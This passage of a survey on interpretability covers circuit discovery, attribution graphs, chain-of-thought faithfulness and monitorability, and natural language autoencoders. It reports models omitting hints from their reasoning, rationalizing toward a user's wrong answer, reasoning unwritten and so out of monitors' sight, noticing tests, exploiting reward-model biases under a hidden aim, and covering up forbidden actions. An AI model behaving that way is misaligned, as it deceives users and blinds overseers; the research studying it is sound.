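A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that the model's attention heads do something similar. They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names. Then they ran the original again, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent for the random names. If the preference for "Mary" fell, that head had been supplying information about the names. They then used the same method to find the heads that influenced those heads.

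Three heads in the last few layers raised the preference for "Mary" the most. On average, these "name movers" gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

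Four earlier heads make the name movers attend less to "John". They pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, but the position matters more. The model therefore relies more on a signal like "not the fourth word" than on one like "not John". The table lists all the roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
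| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

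These 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. But the circuit includes each head only at particular positions in the sentence, so it contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. The remaining heads preserved 87% of the logit difference between the two names. The MLP layers ran as usual, so the test did not measure their contribution, although the model cannot do the task without them.

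A circuit can pass this test and still leave out routes that the model uses. If two parts of a network each produce the right answer, either one alone will look faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or all the heads with one role. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, some made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the whole effect of 3.56. These combinations mixed heads from several roles, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

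A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a logit difference only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Leaving out heads that the model uses improved the faithfulness score, so a good score is weak evidence that a circuit contains everything important.

The circuit did help the researchers predict a weakness. If the model identifies "John" by its repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

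### Later corrections

The same examples raise a problem for the three-step summary. Crossing out every repeated name would leave no name, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in over three-quarters of cases. In a 2024 paper on how circuits generalize, Nainani and colleagues found that the model handled such sentences with the same heads and only some additional input connections. The list of heads therefore fit these sentences better than the description of what the heads do.

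Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads on ordinary text. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit, which makes the model less likely to repeat words naively. This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. In the sentence about the drink, the head lowers the logit of "Mary" because the model is already about to copy it.

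The 87% figure depends on how researchers test the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that small changes in method, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, can alter faithfulness scores considerably. The figure is also an average, and scores vary between sentences. A circuit that preserves 50% of the logit difference for one sentence and 124% for another averages 87%, even though it doesn't match the model closely on either.

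Even a perfect account of this logit difference would not fully explain what the model writes. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task. The gap is probably because accuracy requires "Mary" to have a higher logit than every other token, including words like "the". The circuit does not show why another word ranks first in the remaining fifth of cases.

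### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated much of the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program, ACDC, works backwards from the output through the connections between components. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value it carries when the model processes a different sentence. If this changes the output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, the program permanently deletes the connection.

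One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the task with the two names, ACDC could miss the negative name movers. A faster method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, so it needs only a few runs of the model.

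These programs find connections but do not show what those connections do. AI agents can now attempt that step too, but a famous circuit is a poor test of their ability, because an agent that has read about it can describe it fluently without investigating anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the name circuit, which lists the main types of head and gives numbers for individual heads. GPT-5 cited published work for these and wrongly credited Anthropic with the discovery. It also got a mechanism wrong, writing that the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the logit of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

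### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large unit that may do several jobs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that traces internal features instead of heads, and applied it to single outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how the method works.

They first train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a layer's input to predict its output. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the strengths of the features there are

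aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so the transcoder predicts the output of the MLP in layer l as

ŷˡ = Σ_{k≤l} W_dᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Substituting these predictions for the MLP layers produces a replacement model. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for each token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time. This test excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

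For a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. It would do so no matter how bad the features were, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

Fixing the attention weights makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product. If a source feature s has strength aₛ and connects to a target t with weight wₛₜ, then

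Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

and all the influences on a feature add up to its total input. The attribution graph shows these influences, but not why the attention heads moved information between tokens as they did.

### Making the graph readable

A graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of connections. The researchers rank the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and remove the least influential ones. The table shows the effect of this removal for one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

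| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then names the remaining features and groups similar ones together. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace this step. They need it partly because features tend to be too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature that makes the model output that word, but no feature was active for all twelve.

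The names researchers give to features can also be wrong. In the arithmetic examples, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had often misread features when they looked only at ordinary text. For instance, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can run a complete check like this on features for subjects such as medicine or law.

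### From Dallas to Austin

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a 98% probability. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorized a link between the two cities.

The researchers grouped several features related to Texas, including one for the state's laws and government, under the label "Texas". Other groups represented the word "capital", being about to name a capital ("say a capital"), and being about to say "Austin" ("say Austin"). In the graph, "Dallas" and "state" activate "Texas", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features. A weaker path leads from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

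With invented numbers, the input to "say Austin" might break down like this:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 1.5 |
| "Dallas" (the shortcut) | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.5 |

Here the shortcut supplies 9% of the input, and 13% comes from error nodes that nobody can interpret. Two-step reasoning and a direct association both contribute to the output, so there is no simple answer to whether the model reasoned or remembered.

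The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and added features they had recorded from prompts about other places.

| Features added | Multiplier | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
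| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the model uses its information about the state. "Dallas" remained in the prompt each time, so the shortcut was too weak to preserve the answer "Austin". The last three results are weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because the researchers had to add the features at eight times their recorded strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places outside the United States fit this circuit less naturally.

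### A rhyme chosen in advance

Some causes of an output arise well before the output appears. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line.

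Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position tested. Explaining "rabbit" only by the word just before it, "starving", would therefore miss the main cause. But the researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder misses some plans.

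### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small part of what the model was doing. When the method works, an experienced researcher usually works out the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments.

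Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. A user asked Haiku, in deliberately scrambled spelling, to write malware, and the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. People most want explanations for unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

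A graph can also miss a cause because it shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. If the model then makes up an answer, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers discovered this by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". They had no general way to find the important inactive features among millions.

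### Whether the steps are the model's own

The most serious doubt is whether the replacement model gets its results in the same way as the original, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. In their example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark may strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder compresses such a chain into a single step, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read but hides how the two sets of features affect each other.

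To measure the problem, the researchers made the same changes in the original model and the replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer. The graph did better at estimating how much one feature affects another. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

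The interventions are also less independent of the graph than they seem. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. Some effects inside that range agree with the graph by construction, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the final output. But those changes can be inconsistent. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

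### When several circuits fit

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit and interpretation. For simple logical functions, many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had many interpretations.

A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how the second problem arises. Its value can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone who treats any value above 0.5 as "yes" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is on, while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are on. Both readings fit the neuron's behaviour on every input, but they lead to different descriptions of the algorithm.

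Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that a circuit may be good enough if it lets people predict and change the model's behaviour. The problem is bigger for someone who wants to tell a user *the* reason for an output, since an equally well-supported account might give a different reason.

In larger models, results also vary with the choice of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues repeated a leading automatic method on new samples of prompts, on paraphrases and with different settings, and the circuits it found varied considerably. They recommend treating a circuit like any other statistical estimate and reporting how stable it is. Franco and colleagues found similar variation in the name circuit, whose connections depended on which name came first.

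### Circuits for one prompt

If a circuit for a whole task mixes several mechanisms, it may be better to look for the circuit behind a single answer. Wu and Barez do this in *Query Circuits* (2025). Unlike attribution graphs, their circuits consist of connections in the original model, so they can't include mechanisms that exist only in a replacement model. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance.

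This suggests that the computation behind a single answer can be fairly sparse, although 40% of the performance is a lot to leave unexplained. Query circuits also consist of whole heads and MLP layers, which are the model's own parts but have no ready-made meaning. People can name the parts of an attribution graph, but those parts may not match the model's own.

### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 or Claude, so researchers cannot directly check whether a method has found it. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained transformers with known circuits to make this check possible. They choose an algorithm and assign each of its steps to particular components of a transformer. During training, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and require the output to change as the algorithm's output would if the result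 of the corresponding step were replaced in the same way. They also replace the activations of components outside the circuit and require the output to stay the same.

InterpBench is a set of small transformers with known circuits, including one for the two-name task. Researchers can run a discovery method on them, count the connections it misses or wrongly includes, and reject it if it does badly. A good score is less informative, because their training forces all unused components to have no effect. Ordinary training does not do this, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the kind of component that InterpBench excludes.

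### Two laboratories change their aims

The two companies behind much of this research have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in December 2025, after its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for those problems. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail. It also allows research driven by curiosity, if the work has a time limit and the result is checked on a proxy task.

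In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic research on how a Claude Sonnet model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested. Adding a simple direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

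A commenter on the post objected that people can hardly ever say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that opening up a model takes extra effort, but a proxy task compares the result with methods that skip this effort. Research then survives because it scored well, even if other research taught people more about the model. This objection is strongest for questions about single outputs, because a probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly can be very useful without showing how the model reaches any of its answers.

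In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

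His reasons have more to do with urgency than with the failure of circuit tracing. Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such an incident, researchers need to find out why the model acted as it did on that occasion. They still need to explain single outputs, but these outputs are part of long, unusual episodes that are far harder to trace than a sentence about Dallas.

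## Explanations in words: models' stated reasons and decoded activations

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in fluent sentences. Few older explanation methods offered this. In taxonomies with a category for text explanations, a second model typically wrote them, whereas a language model gives reasons for its own answers. Researchers have also begun to train models to describe another model's activations in words.

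### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's stated reasons do not explain its computation. When a user asks why a model produced an output, the model generates the explanation like any other text, by predicting one token after another. To explain the computation, that text would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. Sarkar holds that the model cannot access these while generating the explanation, so the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the wording of both, but in his view it doesn't solve the problem.

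He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. To illustrate the harm they do, he describes two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful, because people often don't need to know the mechanism. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the model predicted it. Arguments for and against an answer can help a user judge it. He suggests that chatbots should offer such arguments with a disclaimer that the arguments do not explain the model's behaviour.

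But his claim about access is too strong. While a transformer writes E, its attention heads can read the keys and values at the positions of O, which come from the same internal vectors that produced O. Some traces of the earlier computation are therefore available, although the model may not use them. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently did not use them when it wrote that it had carried the 1.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their own activations. He added the direction for a concept to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. A self-report can therefore depend on the model's activations, but a user cannot tell when it does.

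### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Unlike a justification written after the answer, a chain of thought can change the answer, because the model reads the tokens it has already written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that for some tasks the model has to reason in writing. While a transformer processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps for the available layers, the model must therefore write down intermediate results.

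In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever did on others, which suggests that the model did not need the reasoning to reach its answer on those tasks.

A chain of thought can also be informative without being complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says that reading chains of thought could be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and final outputs. Korbak and colleagues also consider the method promising but expect it to miss some misbehaviour.

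### Planting a hint

Researchers can test what a chain of thought leaves out by planting a hint in the prompt, so that they already know one cause of the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

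In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, it connected the phrase to football's 18-yard box and judged the sentence plausible. When the worked examples were biased towards (A), which meant "implausible" here, it wrote that the phrase probably referred to American football or golf, and chose (A).

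Neither model was trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint.

| Hint | How it appeared in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | A professor's supposed view of the right answer |
| Earlier answer | The same answer, attributed to the model earlier in the conversation |
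| Visual pattern | A mark beside the right option in each worked example |
| Metadata | The answer inside a block of technical data |
| Grading code | The answer inside code for scoring the reply |
| Leaked information | A message giving the answer and describing the access to it as unauthorized |

The researchers asked each question with and without a hint and selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Since models sometimes change their answers by chance, they estimated the share of these switches that the hint had caused:

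1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

Here n is the number of options, p is how often the model switched to the hinted answer, and q is how often it switched to any other option. Suppose that with four options, p is 30% and q is 6%. The model then switched to each of the two other options by chance about 3% of the time. About 3 of the 30 percentage points for the hinted answer are therefore probably chance too, and the hint caused 90% of the switches to that answer.

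On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was leaked information, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Further training did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained a model with rewards for correct answers, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, it learned to choose them almost every time, but in five of six set-ups it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

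### What a missing hint proves

If a hint changed the answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain of thought omitted a cause, but the written steps may still have affected the answer. In the question about Rooney, the bias may have changed what the model wrote about football, and that text may then have led it to answer "implausible".

The omission also does not show that the model was hiding something. To hide the hint's influence, the model would have to represent the hint as a cause of its answer, and comparing answers with and without the hint cannot show whether it did.

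Researchers can sometimes settle such questions by tracing the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the right answer is 3. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. An attribution graph showed that it had instead worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would fit.

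These hints were also easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. In August 2025, the evaluation organization METR tried more complicated hints that the models had to reason through to use, and the chains of thought nearly always showed that reasoning. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore a rate for simple hints and doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning appears in writing.

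### How much models can do without writing

The argument that models must write down difficult reasoning is weaker if they can do more of it without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has been testing this in new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

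One of its tests uses mathematics problems that models have to answer without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes. Many tasks that required written reasoning in 2025 probably no longer do.

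According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models can do more without writing if their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture also help. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one without becoming a token. This would remove the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues relied on.

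Developers want lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable. OpenAI's researchers therefore expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve, although they say their measures are imperfect.

Testing a model without written working shows what it *can* leave out, but it is harder to measure how much it does leave out when it is free to write. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra was reasoning less in visible text. Anthropic has looked for unwritten reasoning inside Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it considers much better than its predecessors at working without a chain of thought. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far particular internal states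 had affected the model's actions.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, meaning that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures include both cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test and cases where it did not, so we cannot tell from them how often this reasoning went unwritten. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

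Training can make written reasoning more informative as well as less. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The method helped with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed it. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning of ordinary models. However, a rationalization that leads to answer (A) is also informative about that answer, so the reward alone does not require the model to mention that a hint led it there.

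### Turning activations into text

If a model doesn't write out all of its reasoning, researchers can try to recover the rest from its activations. The logit lens and its successors produce lists of tokens, and sparse autoencoders produce features that someone still has to name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in sentences.

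A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimize the average error

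E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

1 − E ‖h − R(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns to write descriptions through reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they allow a better reconstruction. Neither method requires people to label what the activations mean.

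This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and untrained copies of the model produced nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize passages of text by listing what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. They first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these summaries, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

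In the first stage, Opus 4.5 summarized the text without seeing any activations. Because the reconstructor is a partial copy of the model, it may form a vector from a good summary that is similar to the one the model formed from the original passage. A description of the text can therefore score fairly well even if it contains no information about what the model will do with the text.

### Checking the descriptions

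The two models might have developed a private code, in which the reconstructor interpreted the descriptions differently from a human reader. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tried five tasks where they had a good idea of what an activation should contain. Accuracy improved on all five during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

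Editing a description and measuring the effect on the model is a stronger test. On the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit, before Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation:

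h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,  Δ = R(edited z) − R(z)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In a second experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token made odd answers much more common. This result is harder to dismiss as simply inserting the answer, because the edit did not name any number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the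 researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### From a description to a cause

NLAs have been most useful for finding leads to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data and found them. The NLA thus helped trace an output to its cause in training, which few other methods for language models have done.

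In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for the earlier answer outweighed those for the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

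NLAs can also pick up thoughts about being tested that the model does not write down. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of any of them mentioned a test. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the measured awareness, and adding a direction for "being tested" to the activations raised it.

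These percentages are not estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test, because sampling more tokens would raise them and the method can miss awareness that the model states plainly. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to a written statement of that awareness.

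Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. The model had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and its training data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper on those biases. With an NLA, the agent could discover the aim without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the modified model, so it may have learned about the biases from that model's parameters. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

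### Descriptions that are wrong

NLAs regularly describe things that are not in the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions of the rabbit couplet quoted a line of verse that was not in the prompt. Further training did not make such false claims much rarer, and the writing in the descriptions got worse as training went on.

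Most false claims were at least related to the text, and claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

Readers can check a description's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post that tests the method independently, does not call even implausible descriptions false. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, it is probably wrong about the computation, but the model could conceivably have represented dogs. Rules of thumb for judging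 claims about the text may not hold for claims about the model's thinking.

The verbalizer is also a large language model, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a given phrase. The verbalizer may draw a sensible inference that the original model never made. Even a correct description covers only one vector at one layer. It may show that "rabbit" was present at the line break without showing how the model chose that word or how the plan affected the next line.

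The method also uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The episodes that safety researchers most want to explain are often longer than that, so researchers have to choose which parts to examine.

### Asking about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues showed that language models trained on several kinds of question could also answer new kinds. For example, an oracle could often identify a secret word that another model had learned to hint at without saying. On all four main tests, their best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

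Training an oracle on questions requires examples with known answers, which researchers typically get by putting the relevant information in a prompt. This limits what they can train it on. An NLA needs no questions or answers, so its descriptions can include information nobody thought to ask about. Before reading the descriptions, the researchers had no particular reason to ask whether Opus 4.6 represented an English-speaking user as Russian.

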